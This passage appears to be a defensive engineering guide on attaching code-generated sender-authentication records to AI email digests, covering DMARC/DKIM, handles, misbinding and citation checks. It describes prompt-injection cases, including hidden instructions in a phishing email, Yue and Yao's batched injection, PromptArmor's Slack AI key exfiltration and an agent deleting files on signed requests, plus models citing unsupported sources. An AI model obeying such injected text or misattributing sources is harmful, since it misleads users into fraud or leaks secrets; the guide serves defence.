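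Their document, dated 22 April 2026, is a draft. The IETF publishes these email standards. According to the charter of its DMARC working group, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance*, the group now exists only to retire ARC and is due to request approval in November 2026. The charter describes ARC's uptake as slight, but Seth (2026), who took part in the discussion that preceded it, reported evidence of strong adoption. In July, members were still debating whether they agreed on the change (IETF mailing-list archive, 2026). DKIM2, a successor to DKIM, is still being developed and may include signed statements about how each server handled a message.

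For now, code should leave message C's result as a DMARC failure. Any ARC chain can go in a separate field, but it should count only if Northfield runs the forwarder or has vetted it. Adams and Levine accept continued use of ARC in controlled settings like these.

When a mailing list replaces the From address with its own, DMARC passes for the list's domain, and the checked sender is the list. Acme's name may still appear in the display name, but it is no more verified there than Dana's name in message B.

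### Quoted text and attachments

A source record describes the message that arrived, but much of the text in that message may have come from somewhere else. Suppose Tom, a colleague of Priya's, receives a copy of message B and forwards it to her with the note "Can you deal with this?" His mail program pastes the fraudulent text below the note, under a line reading "From: Dana Ortiz". Tom's email passes DMARC for northfield.example, matches the staff directory and gets a high trust level. That level is correct for his note, but the request to pay Acme today is now part of a trusted message. The source record for his copy of message B, which contains mail-relay.example, is in Tom's mailbox.

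Code can try to separate the quoted part by looking for common markers, such as angle brackets at the start of each line or "Dana wrote:". These markers vary between mail programs and languages, and an attacker can omit or fake them. The sender also writes the headers that link a reply to an earlier email, so those headers are no better as evidence.

A stronger method compares the quoted passage with messages already in the mailbox. If the passage exactly matches a message that has its own source record, code can link the two. If it matches nothing, code should give the passage a separate record with no authentication result and a low trust level. When code can't find the boundary, the outer record should describe Tom as the text's sender, not its author.

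Forwarding an email as an attachment preserves its original headers, which may include an Authentication-Results header with Northfield's own identifier. Kucherawy advises mail programs to ignore that header because the attached message has left the organisation's control and come back, servers seldom remove such headers from attachments, and any genuine result may be long out of date.

Similarly, a DKIM signature that covers the whole body also covers other attached files, but it doesn't show who created an attached invoice.

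### Chat messages

In chat, the platform authenticates the account when its user logs in, and code can get the account's permanent user ID from the platform's interface. The code should store the display name only as an unverified claim. Comparing user IDs in code would have protected the agent Ash from the person posing as "Chris".

The record for a chat message should name the platform and workspace as well as the user ID, because a guest from another company can have an equally permanent ID. On several platforms a bot can post under any name, so its messages should carry the bot's ID and be treated as coming from the bot, even when it relays what a person typed elsewhere. As with email, checking the sender of a message does not authenticate any text quoted or pasted into it.

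### When a pass misleads

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested ten popular email providers and nineteen mail clients and found eighteen ways to defeat sender checks. All eighteen depend on two programs reading the same message differently. They assumed that the impersonated domain had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and that the receiver rejected messages that failed DMARC.

Some attacks worked inside the receiving server at six of the ten providers. In one, the attacker sends a message with an envelope address at a subdomain that doesn't exist, such as nowhere.acme.example. Some SPF programs find no policy for that subdomain and instead check the name that the connecting machine gave at the start of the connection. The attacker owns that domain, so SPF reports a pass. Some DMARC programs then treat the pass as applying to the envelope address, whose domain counts as a match for acme.example.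 The server writes a genuine header with a false result, and the source record would copy it with no sign of an error.

All ten providers were vulnerable to a different kind of attack, in which the server authenticates one address and the mail client displays another. A summariser also reads the From line and may read a different address from the one the server authenticated, so code should compare the address it reads with `header.from` and reject ambiguous From lines.

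Chen and colleagues also reused genuine signed emails. A DKIM signature can cover only the first part of the body, up to a length given in an optional tag, and an attacker can add text after that point without breaking the signature. Code can check for the tag and treat any signature that has it as incomplete. The providers may have fixed many of these faults since 2020, but any new mail program can introduce the same kind of mismatch.

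A pass can be correct and still mislead. In Kucherawy's example, the owner of examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can sign mail and pass every check. Code handles this better than people do, because northfie1d.example and northfield.example are different strings and only the second is in the directory. The record would give such a message a low trust level unless someone had mistakenly added the false domain to the supplier register.

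Email headers don't show that an account has been compromised. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack that the email security company staged. According to Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat*, the attackers started in one employee's mailbox, where they had the AI assistant write to the chief executive in that employee's style. They then took over the chief executive's account by stealing a session token, the credential that keeps a user logged in, and found a pending payment of $247,500. From that account they asked the finance team to change the bank details, and the team sent them the money.

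A source record would have accurately shown a pass, a directory match and a high trust level for that request. Confirming by email wouldn't have helped either, because the attackers had created a rule that hid the finance team's messages from the chief executive and forwarded them to the attackers' own address, where they could reply. A vendor's demonstration can't show how often this happens, but the steps are plausible, and they defeat every check described so far.

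In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a real phishing email that Barracuda had analysed. It came from a public-sector domain, had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, and carried a spam score that marked it as trusted. It contained a password-protected attachment for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Those instructions could make a summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. The report doesn't give the message's SPF, DKIM or DMARC results, so the sender may have forged the address or taken over the account. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

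The sample is a good reason to keep spam scores and domain reputation out of the authentication field. Both are guesses about whether a message is unwanted, and both were wrong here. Code could have recorded the matching "From" and "To" addresses as a conflict, although people sometimes email themselves.

### Authentic and authorised

Code must store each source record where neither the model nor a sender can alter it. This is harder for an agent with long-term memory, because tools and other programs may write to the same store. To detect changes, code can sign each record by computing a tag from the record's content and a secret key, then later reject any record whose tag doesn't match.

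Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this on agent memory records. A checking program received 750 bad records, 150 of each of five kinds: signed with the wrong key, altered after signing, too old, already used once, or not signed at all. It rejected all 750 before any model ran. Leong describes this as a test of whether the program works correctly, not of how well it would resist a determined attacker. A correct program always rejects a wrong tag, so the figure is not a success rate in the usual sense.

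Even a simple check can contain mistakes. In separate tests, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the age limit because its computed age was negative. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this error, and Leong has since fixed it. The test program also left a gap between the check and the prompt, because it built the model's input from the text it had submitted for checking instead of the content stored in the approved record. A summariser can close this gap by checking the text against the hash in its source record just before sending it to the model.

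Leong then tried records with valid signatures and harmful requests. The agent in this test could delete files only with a token, a permit that named one folder and was issued by code outside the model. The record came from a tool entitled to sign it and contained a request to delete files. Security researchers call such a tool a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

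Code blocked all 123 attempts the agent made without a token and, when it had one, all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. Thirty-four of those 83 attempts used a link that appeared to be inside the folder but led out of it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, for much the same reason that Chen and colleagues' attacks worked.

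But when the request named files inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 when the models had room for longer answers. The signature was valid and the token covered the folder, but neither could show that the user didn't want the files deleted.

Leong's paper is a single-author preprint with no released code or data and no independent replication. The version of 20 October 2026 withdraws several claims made in the first version, including that the code was public. The rejections need little independent confirmation because they follow from how signatures work. The 31 of 42 result is weaker evidence because it comes from only three models and sixteen prepared texts across all the token tests, and it concerns file deletion, not email.

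The same distinction applies to Priya's inbox. A message is authentic if it came from the source it claims, and authorised if that source has the right to make the request it contains. The email standards use "authorised" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion. Kucherawy uses it to mean that a domain has approved the route by which a message arrived. Message B is authorised in that sense because mail-relay.example permits the machine that sent it, but its author has no right to order a payment from Northfield.

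A source record should therefore have no field called "authorised". Message A's record shows that the request to hold the Acme payment until Friday came from Dana's account. Northfield's payment rules determine whether a finance director can hold a payment by email, or change a supplier's bank details without a phone call, and code can't work that out from the headers.

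## Attaching the record to each summary by code

Once every message has a source record, the program still has to put the right record beside the right summary. The simplest way is to keep the model out of that step:

```
for each message:
    record  = source_records[message.id]
    body    = visible_text(message)
    if hash(body) != record.hash: stop and report an error
    summary = call_model(instructions, body)
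    digest.add(record, summary)
```

The program uses the model only through `call_model`, which sends it the instructions and the message body. The record stays in the program's memory. When the reply arrives, the program uses the call's identifier to join the summary to that message's record. The model never receives the trust marker, so it can't drop or alter it, and a digest of fifty messages no longer depends on the model copying fifty markers accurately.

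Nylas, which sells developers an interface to email accounts, divides the work similarly in its guide to preventing prompt injection. Its sample function takes a whole message but puts only the body into the prompt, between tags that mark it as untrusted, and asks the model only for a category. Nylas describes the split as "code decides who and whether, the model decides what to say". This description refers to outgoing mail, where code checks each recipient against an approved list before sending. The sample doesn't attach an authentication result to the category, but the program still has the original message when the model responds, so a developer could add one in a few lines.

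### One call per message

If each message gets its own call, the program can match every reply to its message by the call that produced it. Separate calls also keep message B's text from influencing message A's summary, since the model doesn't see B while it summarises A.

For both guarantees to hold, each call must start without earlier messages, summaries or assistant memory, and code must match each reply to the call that produced it, since parallel calls can return in any order. A program that stores summaries for reuse should file each one under its message's identifier and hash.

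Some research software already works like this. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a program that extracts facts from abstracts of case reports on sarcoma, a group of cancers. It makes a separate request for every pairing of an abstract with one of 53 data fields, so the program doesn't rely on the model to identify which abstract an answer came from.

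The separation also blocks a known attack. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, put five unrelated questions in one prompt and added an instruction to one of them, such as to end every answer with a link to a certain website. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of questions with GPT-4o and 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut those figures to 46.2% and 0.7%. When the attacker also told the model to ignore that defence, the figures rose to 80.9% and 1.7%. Most of the models tested date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But with one message per call, the instruction cannot affect any other message's summary, whichever model the application uses.

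Messages can affect each other even without an attacker. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had models grade 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and had the models grade them again. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters changed 11–22% of their decisions when judging harmful comments or marking short answers. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion, changed 6–15%. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items had a smaller effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed because errors in one direction offset errors in the other, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the changed decisions.

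They traced the effect to both the neighbouring texts and the verdicts the model had already written. On an easy task, giving star ratings to reviews, only 3–4% of decisions changed. They didn't test summaries, but deciding whether a new bank account is worth mentioning is a less clear-cut judgment, and newsletters that arrived the same morning might change it.

### Many messages in one call

An application can instead send all the messages together and give each one a handle, a short identifier that the model returns with the summary. Developers usually ask for the reply in JSON, a text format for structured data. For Priya's inbox it might be:

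```
[{"handle": "q4mz", "summary": "Asks you to hold the Acme payment until Friday."},
 {"handle": "t9hb", "summary": "Asks you to pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to a new account."},
 {"handle": "k2wd", "summary": "Sends Acme's invoice."}]
```

Code keeps a private list that links each handle to a source record. Before using the model's reply, it checks that the reply contains every handle it sent exactly once and no others. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used this method when models screened 1,131 research papers. They gave each paper a stable identifier, checked the output for missing or duplicated identifiers and malformed rows, and used the identifiers to link the decisions back to the papers.

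Models make the errors that these checks catch. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a test in which models had to choose genes from a table. ChatGPT and Gemini returned only identifiers that were in the table, but Claude returned 20 per run that were not. Random variation didn't explain the errors, so repeating a request may not prevent this kind of error.

Models tend to make more errors when they have to return longer lists. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), a model ranked photographs of people and had to return each photograph's number exactly once. It failed less than 1% of the time with fewer than 16 photographs, but the failure rate rose steeply beyond that, until as many as a third of queries needed a second or third call. After those calls, at most 2.6% remained invalid. Text can be easier to handle in long lists. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation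 costs* (2026), Pipal, Vogel and colleagues had eight models label tweets in batches of up to 1,000, and for six of them the program never failed to parse more than 1.5% of the output.

The form of the handle also matters. Many mail and database systems use UUIDs, which are random identifiers 36 characters long. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale asked Claude Haiku to group 200 items under 100 identifiers. The model averaged 48.5 errors with UUIDs and 6 with short whole numbers, counting misspelled identifiers, dropped identifiers and wrong totals. The difference disappeared when the test was half that size. Hale ran each version only twice and was writing for Boundary, which makes tools for this kind of work, but the gap is large.

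Models can confuse whole-number identifiers with the figures in messages about money. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) reports that this sometimes happened with the company's prompts, which are full of amounts and percentages, but gives no error counts. To avoid the confusion, Dexter's code generates random six-character handles for each request and converts them back afterwards. Random handles are also harder for a fraudster to guess. If he knows that messages are numbered from 1, he can write "the summary of message 1 is" in an email, but he can't predict a handle such as `q4mz`. He can still refer to a message by its sender, as in "the message from Dana".

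Some programs match results by position instead of using handles. Pipal and colleagues, for example, asked for a list of labels in the same order as the tweets. If the model skips one label and repeats another, the list has the right length, but every label between the two mistakes is assigned to the wrong tweet. Handles make this error detectable.

### When two valid handles change places

Suppose the model puts `q4mz` on the summary of message B and `t9hb` on the summary of message A. The model returns each of the three handles once, so every check passes. The digest then shows the request to pay today beside Dana's authenticated account. This error, called misbinding, attaches a correct source record to text from a different message. Here it is worse than showing no marker.

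Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related error in *Right Values, Wrong Places*. They gave models a shuffled list of records, such as pupils with their school and class, and asked them to return it as nested JSON. The prompt supplied all the information and rules, so a simple program could have done this perfectly. In 24 trials of 48 records each, using a structure with five levels, Qwen3.5-9B put 111 records under the wrong valid identifier but left their values intact. A schema, a formal description of the permitted output, can't catch this error because a pupil listed in the wrong class still fits the description.

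The models did better with a simpler, two-level structure, which is closer to a plain list of summaries. The six models kept but misplaced less than 1% of values, and the two largest made no mistakes in 24 trials. These figures suggest that a capable model will rarely misbind items in a short, flat list by accident. They don't give an error rate for digests, because writing summaries is a different task from moving records and a sender may try to cause a swap.

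Zhang and colleagues also found two ways to reduce misplacement. When no two records shared any part of their identifiers, Qwen's 111 misplaced records fell to 8. When the input was already in the required output order, the number fell to zero. A developer can apply both findings by using handles that don't resemble each other and asking for summaries in the order the messages appear. If Priya wants urgent messages first, code can sort them afterwards.

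Asking a model to check for swaps is less promising. Zhang and colleagues told models to verify each record's position before answering, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped rows in a table so that facts were credited to the wrong source documents, then asked a model to review the table. It missed the swap and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. Newer models may do better, but that isn't guaranteed.

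Code can catch some swaps if the model must return a short quotation with each summary. The sarcoma program requires one for every answer and rejects the answer if the words don't occur in the abstract. In a digest, code would look for the quotation in the message that the handle identifies. This should work well against accidents, because Zhang and colleagues found that the fields of a misplaced record nearly always move together. The quotation would end up under the same wrong handle as the summary, and code wouldn't find it in that handle's message. The check works less well against an attacker, who could try to get the model to pair a quotation from message A with the request in message B.

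### Asking the model to repeat the sender

In the loosest arrangement, the model receives the messages with their From lines and an instruction to name the sender of each request, then writes ordinary prose. Code can search the digest for an address, but finding one in a paragraph doesn't establish which request it belongs to, so code can't check the attributions.

Models also copy text less reliably than one might expect. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a test in which models only had to copy a list of precise numbers into a short program. Some copied short lists reliably, but models also left out numbers, and repeated runs of the same prompt could omit different ones. An email address is easier to copy than a long list of decimals, but even if the model copied message B's display name perfectly, Dana's real address would appear in the digest.

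### What fifty messages cost

Separate calls repeat the instructions every time. For 50 messages of 600 tokens each and a 200-token prompt, the input comes to:

50 × (600 + 200) = 40,000 tokens in separate calls

50 × 600 + 200 = 30,200 tokens in one call

The single call saves 9,800 tokens, or just under a quarter. Handles add a little to the second figure. Hale counts 24 tokens per UUID, so fifty UUIDs would add 1,200 tokens to the input and another 1,200 to the output.

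Pipal and colleagues report savings of over 80%, and six of their eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets. Repeated instructions made up most of the cost because tweets are short and the prompts included worked examples. Emails are much longer, so an email summariser would save less. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt and recovering most of the expense by caching, where the model's server processes the shared instructions once and reuses the result. Some providers cache only longer prompts, so 200 tokens may be too few.

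| | One call per message | One call with handles | Free text naming senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links summary to record | the program's own call | a handle that the model returns | a name that the model writes |
| Faults that code can exclude | any mismatch between message and record | unknown, missing and repeated handles | none reliably |
| Can one message alter another's summary? | no | yes | yes |
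| Input for 50 messages | 40,000 tokens | 30,200, plus handles | 30,200, plus From lines |

For mail that could lead to a payment, ruling out misbinding is well worth the 9,800 tokens. An application that has to use fewer tokens can put messages in the same call only when their source records have the same checked sender, authentication result, conflicts and trust level, which would keep messages A and B in separate calls. Ten notices from one authenticated supplier could share a call. If the model swapped two of them, each summary would link to the wrong original but still show the right sender.

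### The name inside the summary

The summary's text can still be wrong when the record is correct. The sender of message B probably signed it "Dana", so the model may write "Dana asks you to pay Acme today" even without the From line. Priya may then trust that sentence more than the domain printed beside it.

The first remedy is to instruct the model to describe only the message's contents and omit the sender, beginning with a verb such as "asks" or "reports". The model will usually comply, and if it doesn't, the source record is unchanged.

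Code then supplies the missing subject by writing an opening from the source record, such as "Message from mail-relay.example", and putting the model's text after it. It uses a small set of templates, one for each kind of record, so the same record always produces the same opening. The template for an authenticated colleague can name the person's account. The one for an unknown sender gives the domain, and the one for a failed check gives the claimed address, marked as unconfirmed. The prose is a little stiff, but the reader gets the real domain in the sentence without relying on the model to include it.

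In the third step, code checks the summary for names that conflict with the record, using the staff directory and the sender's claimed display name. If a summary of message B contains "Dana", code can prompt the model once more for a version without the name. If the name is still there, code keeps the summary and adds a note that is true however the summary uses the name: "This summary mentions Dana Ortiz. The message did not come from her known address."

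This search will raise false alarms because people often mention their colleagues, as when Tom writes that Dana has approved the budget. Code can limit the note to messages with a low trust level or a recorded conflict, where a mistaken identity would do the most harm. It shouldn't delete the name or replace it with "the sender", since Dana may be the subject of the message and not its supposed author. The search also misses "your finance director", "she" and most nicknames. The code-written opening is more important than the search because it is correct even when the search finds nothing.

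### When the output is malformed

A model can return broken JSON, stop halfway, return nothing, or refuse. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, advises developers to enforce structured output in the call and always check the result for refusals and other errors. This applies to single-message calls too. Without a check, "I can't help with that" could appear in the digest as if it were an email's content.

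When validation fails, code can ask the model again. The sarcoma program sends the rejected answer back to the model with the reason and allows up to three attempts. If all three fail, it leaves the field out and logs the last error, so that nobody confuses a failed extraction with a report that didn't mention the fact. A digest likewise needs to distinguish a message that contains no request from one for which the model produced no usable summary.

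The choice of fallback depends on the task. *Likert or Not* (2025) had models rate documents for relevance and gave a document a score of zero after three failed retries. That is reasonable for a ranking experiment, but in an inbox it would push a message to the bottom because of a software fault. It would also let senders hide messages by including text designed to break the model's output.

Code should therefore print the opening line for every message, whether or not it has a summary. If the summary of message B failed, Priya would see this text, all of it written by code: "Message from mail-relay.example. No summary available. Open the message to read it."

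When several messages share a call, one bad entry casts doubt on the rest. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for ranking documents with language models, sorts malformed replies into wrong format, repeated documents and missing documents. Suppose that `t9hb` comes back twice and `q4mz` is missing. One of the two summaries under `t9hb` may belong to message A, but code cannot reliably tell which, so it should discard the whole reply and summarise the messages again in separate calls. These extra calls are needed only when a reply is malformed.

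### Priya's digest, assembled

The program makes three calls for Priya's messages. For A, the model returns "Asks you to hold the Acme payment until Friday." For B, it returns "Dana asks you to pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to a new account." The record for B has a low trust level and a conflict over Dana's name, so code requests another version, and this time the model leaves the name out. For C, it returns "Sends Acme's invoice." Code adds the openings:

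> Message from Dana Ortiz's account at northfield.example: Asks you to hold the Acme payment until Friday.
>
> Message from mail-relay.example, which is not in your company's directories, with Dana Ortiz's name and address as the display name: Asks you to pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to a new account.
>
> Message claiming to be from billing@acme.example (domain unconfirmed): Sends Acme's invoice.

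This digest restores what "Dana asks you to pay Acme today" left out, but it is longer, and Priya has to notice for herself that the first two messages conflict. A model could point out the conflict only if it read both messages in the same call. The call's identifier would then map to two source records, and code would need another way to determine which one supports each sentence.

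## Attributing single sentences when a summary merges several messages

Suppose that the assistant sends Priya's three messages in one call, so that the model can point out the conflict between two of them. It asks for a short paragraph about Acme and gets this back:

> Dana wants you to hold the Acme payment until Friday. Another message asks you to pay the invoice today, to a new account. Acme has sent the invoice.

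The paragraph is accurate, but the call's identifier now leads to three source records, so code can't use it to match each sentence to its message. Sentence order doesn't help either, because a model can merge two messages into one sentence or spread one message over several.

Developers usually ask the model to cite its sources, for instance by writing a message's handle after each sentence. Code can check that the handle exists, but the model chose it, so somebody still has to check that the sentence came from that message.

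### How far to trust a model's citations

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used that source to produce the claim. A model that answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree has given a correct but unfaithful citation.

They studied what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite at all. The model answered each simple factual question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of beginning a citation. That likelihood depended a lot on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document, and the model's representation of its own answer mattered less than they had expected. If a summariser relies on the same name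 matching, Priya's inbox is a hard case, because messages A and B both contain Dana's name and Acme's. This was a small model from 2024, though, and larger ones may work differently.

Newer models also cite pages that don't support what they write. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models by having them write web research reports for 130 questions. Code extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39–77% of the cited claims were judged to be supported. Checking relevance wouldn't help Priya either, because all three of her messages are about Acme.

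Accuracy fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed dropped from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 80% to 58%. The links stayed live and relevant throughout.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a digest of short emails. The parser applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to support. The judge was also a model, which the researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers had calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. However, in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result from 2025, when Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the cited source, even with web search.

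A model can also leave the source out. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models a quotation with its author's name and asked for a one-sentence summary of the context in which the author wrote it. They counted how often the answer failed to name the right author. GLM-5 failed less than 2% of the time for every demographic group of authors, while GPT-OSS-120B failed 15–32% of the time. GPT-5.1 failed for 4.2% of quotations by White authors and 12.1% of those by Asian authors. The prompt didn't ask the models to name the author, but many summarisers' prompts don't either.

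### Listing every source

The simplest method makes no attempt to attribute single sentences. Under the paragraph, code prints every message that the call contained:

> Written from 3 messages: one from Dana Ortiz's account at northfield.example; one from mail-relay.example, which is not in your company's directories, with Dana Ortiz's name and address as the display name; and one from billing@acme.example (domain unconfirmed).

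The model can't remove an entry from this list. The list is complete as long as code also adds anything else that went into the call, such as earlier summaries or the assistant's memory.

But Priya can't tell from the list under the paragraph which sentence came from mail-relay.example. With three messages, she can open them to find out. With fifty, the list would name half the people she deals with, and she would soon stop reading it. A single trust level for the paragraph would be no more precise, because the lowest-source rule (output drawn from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one) would make it "low" despite Dana's genuine message. The list therefore suits merges of two or three messages.

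### Searching for a quotation

With the second method, the model returns a handle and an exact quotation for each sentence it writes:

```
{"sentence": "Another message asks you to pay the invoice today, to a new account.",
 "handle": "t9hb",
 "quotation": "pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to the new account"}
```

Code looks up the message with that handle and searches its text for the quotation. It first normalises both, turning line breaks and runs of spaces into single spaces, curly quotation marks into straight ones, and different encodings of the same accented letter into one form. The matching should not be much looser than this, because a search that tolerated one wrong character would accept "do now pay" for "do not pay", and 45,000 for 46,000.

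Code should also require a quotation of several words, because a single word can match every message, as "Acme" does here. If the quotation occurs in more than one message in the call, code should list all of them as possible sources. Code should attribute a quotation from text that Tom forwarded to that text's own source record, not to Tom's.

Current models can quote accurately. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools the same 102 scientific articles and asked each tool to fill in a table with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script searched the articles for every quotation, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphenation and line numbers.

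| Tool | Quotations found word for word | Passing mentions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 of 100 | 66 of 84 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 101 of 101 | 34 of 84 |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 65 of 84 |

The last column shows a different kind of error. The articles all mentioned a weather pattern called the Spanish plume, 84 of them only in passing, and the tools had to classify how central it was to each one. They classed 40–79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions. Two of the three tools quoted flawlessly but still misclassified many of the articles they quoted, which a script that checks quotations can't detect.

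The search does catch quotations from the wrong document. In a longer piece on the same articles, NotebookLM credited one article with a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Searching the named article would have exposed the error. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to find it by hand, because quotations in running prose don't come in separate fields that a script can read. A digest program should therefore collect the handle and quotation in separate fields, even if Priya sees only a paragraph.

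Some systems skip the model's citation and have software look for the most similar passage after the model has written its answer. This leaves no model citation to check, but the software's match is a guess. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a comparison of several ways to cite exact passages, the passage with the highest similarity score was not necessarily the most faithful evidence. Messages A and B share a name, a supplier and a payment, so similarity is a poor way to choose between them.

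### The check applied to "Dana asks you to pay Acme today"

Suppose message A reads "Please hold the Acme payment until Friday" and message B reads "Please pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to the new account below", each with Dana's name at the end. The model writes "Dana asks you to pay Acme today". The model's citation for that sentence determines whether it passes.

| Message cited | Quotation | Result |
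|---|---|---|
| none | none | rejected, if code requires a citation |
| A | "Please pay Acme today" | rejected: the words are in neither message |
| A | "pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today" | rejected: the words are in B, not A |
| A | "the Acme payment until Friday" | passes |
| B | "pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today" | passes |
| A and B | "hold the Acme payment until Friday" and "pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today" | passes |

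The fourth version is the most dangerous because the quoted words are genuine, so code prints the marker for Dana's authenticated account beside a request she never made. In the fifth, the citation is right and the marker shows mail-relay.example, but the sentence still names Dana. The search for conflicting names that code already runs on single-message summaries would catch this error, because B's source record has a conflict. In the last version, the reader sees both markers and could easily conclude that Dana's account backs the request.

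A match proves that the quoted words occur in the cited message, but not that the summary sentence follows from them. Printing the quotation beside the sentence helps, since Priya would see "the Acme payment until Friday" next to a claim that Dana wants the money paid today. However, she would notice the mismatch only if she read both, and she may not, because people use digests to read less.

A second model could judge whether each quotation supports its sentence, and it would probably detect the mismatch in the fourth version. That model would also be reading text that a fraudster may have written, and Ramnath and colleagues found such judges unreliable at spotting misattributed speakers. A developer can reasonably use one to flag sentences for rewriting, but a pass should not change the trust marker.

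### When an uncited message shaped the answer

A matching quotation also doesn't rule out influence from the other messages in the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what AI agents do, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) points out that the cited source may not be the one that drove the answer, and that ordinary support checks cover only the cited source.

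PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an early case from August 2024, a test the security company ran on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. A user had saved a secret key for a software service in a private channel. An attacker in the same workspace couldn't read that channel, but posted instructions to the assistant in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it replied with a false error message and a link that would send the key to the attacker if the user clicked it. The reply cited only the user's private channel.

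In a second test, the assistant again showed a link from the attacker, but this time cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random. Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and said that all members can search public channels by design. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

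The citation in the first test correctly gave the private channel as the key's source but omitted the attacker's post. If Slack AI had quoted the key as its evidence, a search of that channel would have found it, and the citation would have passed. A code-generated list of every message in the call would have included the attacker's post. The full list is therefore worth keeping available, perhaps behind a link, even when each sentence has its own citation.

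To test directly whether a message influenced a sentence, code can leave that message out, run the summary again and check whether the sentence changes. Doing this for every message in a fifty-message call takes fifty more calls. Models also vary their wording between runs, so a small change is weak evidence that the message influenced the sentence.

### Letting code copy the passage

In the third method, code splits each message into numbered sentences before calling the model. The model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects as relevant, and code prints those sentences from the stored text, so the model doesn't write the quotations. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Matt Yeung described a pattern of this kind in 2024 under the name Deterministic Quoting. It was meant to guarantee that readers see quotations exactly as they appear in the source.

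To report a conflict, the model need not write any prose at all. It can choose a label from a fixed list and add the passages:

```
{"label": "possible conflict", "passages": ["q4mz.1", "t9hb.1"]}
```

Code turns this into a note:

> These messages may conflict. A message from Dana Ortiz's account at northfield.example reads, "Please hold the Acme payment until Friday." A message from mail-relay.example, which is not in your company's directories, has Dana Ortiz's name and address as its display name and reads, "Please pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today, to the new account below."

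The sentence "Dana asks you to pay Acme today" can't appear here, because code generated or copied every word. Priya gets the warning she needed, with the right source beside each half.

The model still chooses which passages to show, and it can choose badly. Suppose the real Dana writes, "I've just had an email with this in it. Pay Acme today. Please ignore it." If the model selects only the middle sentence, code will print "Pay Acme today" beside Dana's authenticated account. The quotation and sender are both correct, but the reader gets the opposite of what Dana meant. Code can reduce this risk by also printing the sentences on either side, though this makes the digest longer.

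Whoever wrote message B could also try to stop the model from reporting a conflict. An application should therefore show conflict notes alongside the message-by-message digest, not in place of it. If the model misses the conflict or an attacker suppresses it, Priya still sees the request to wait until Friday on its own line.

### Provider features that return source positions

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that works much like the third method, so developers don't have to build all of this themselves. The developer sends documents with the request, and the API splits plain text and PDFs into sentences or keeps the blocks the developer has prepared. The response arrives in pieces, and each piece can carry a list of citations. For plain text, a citation gives the document's number, the start and end positions, and the words between them.

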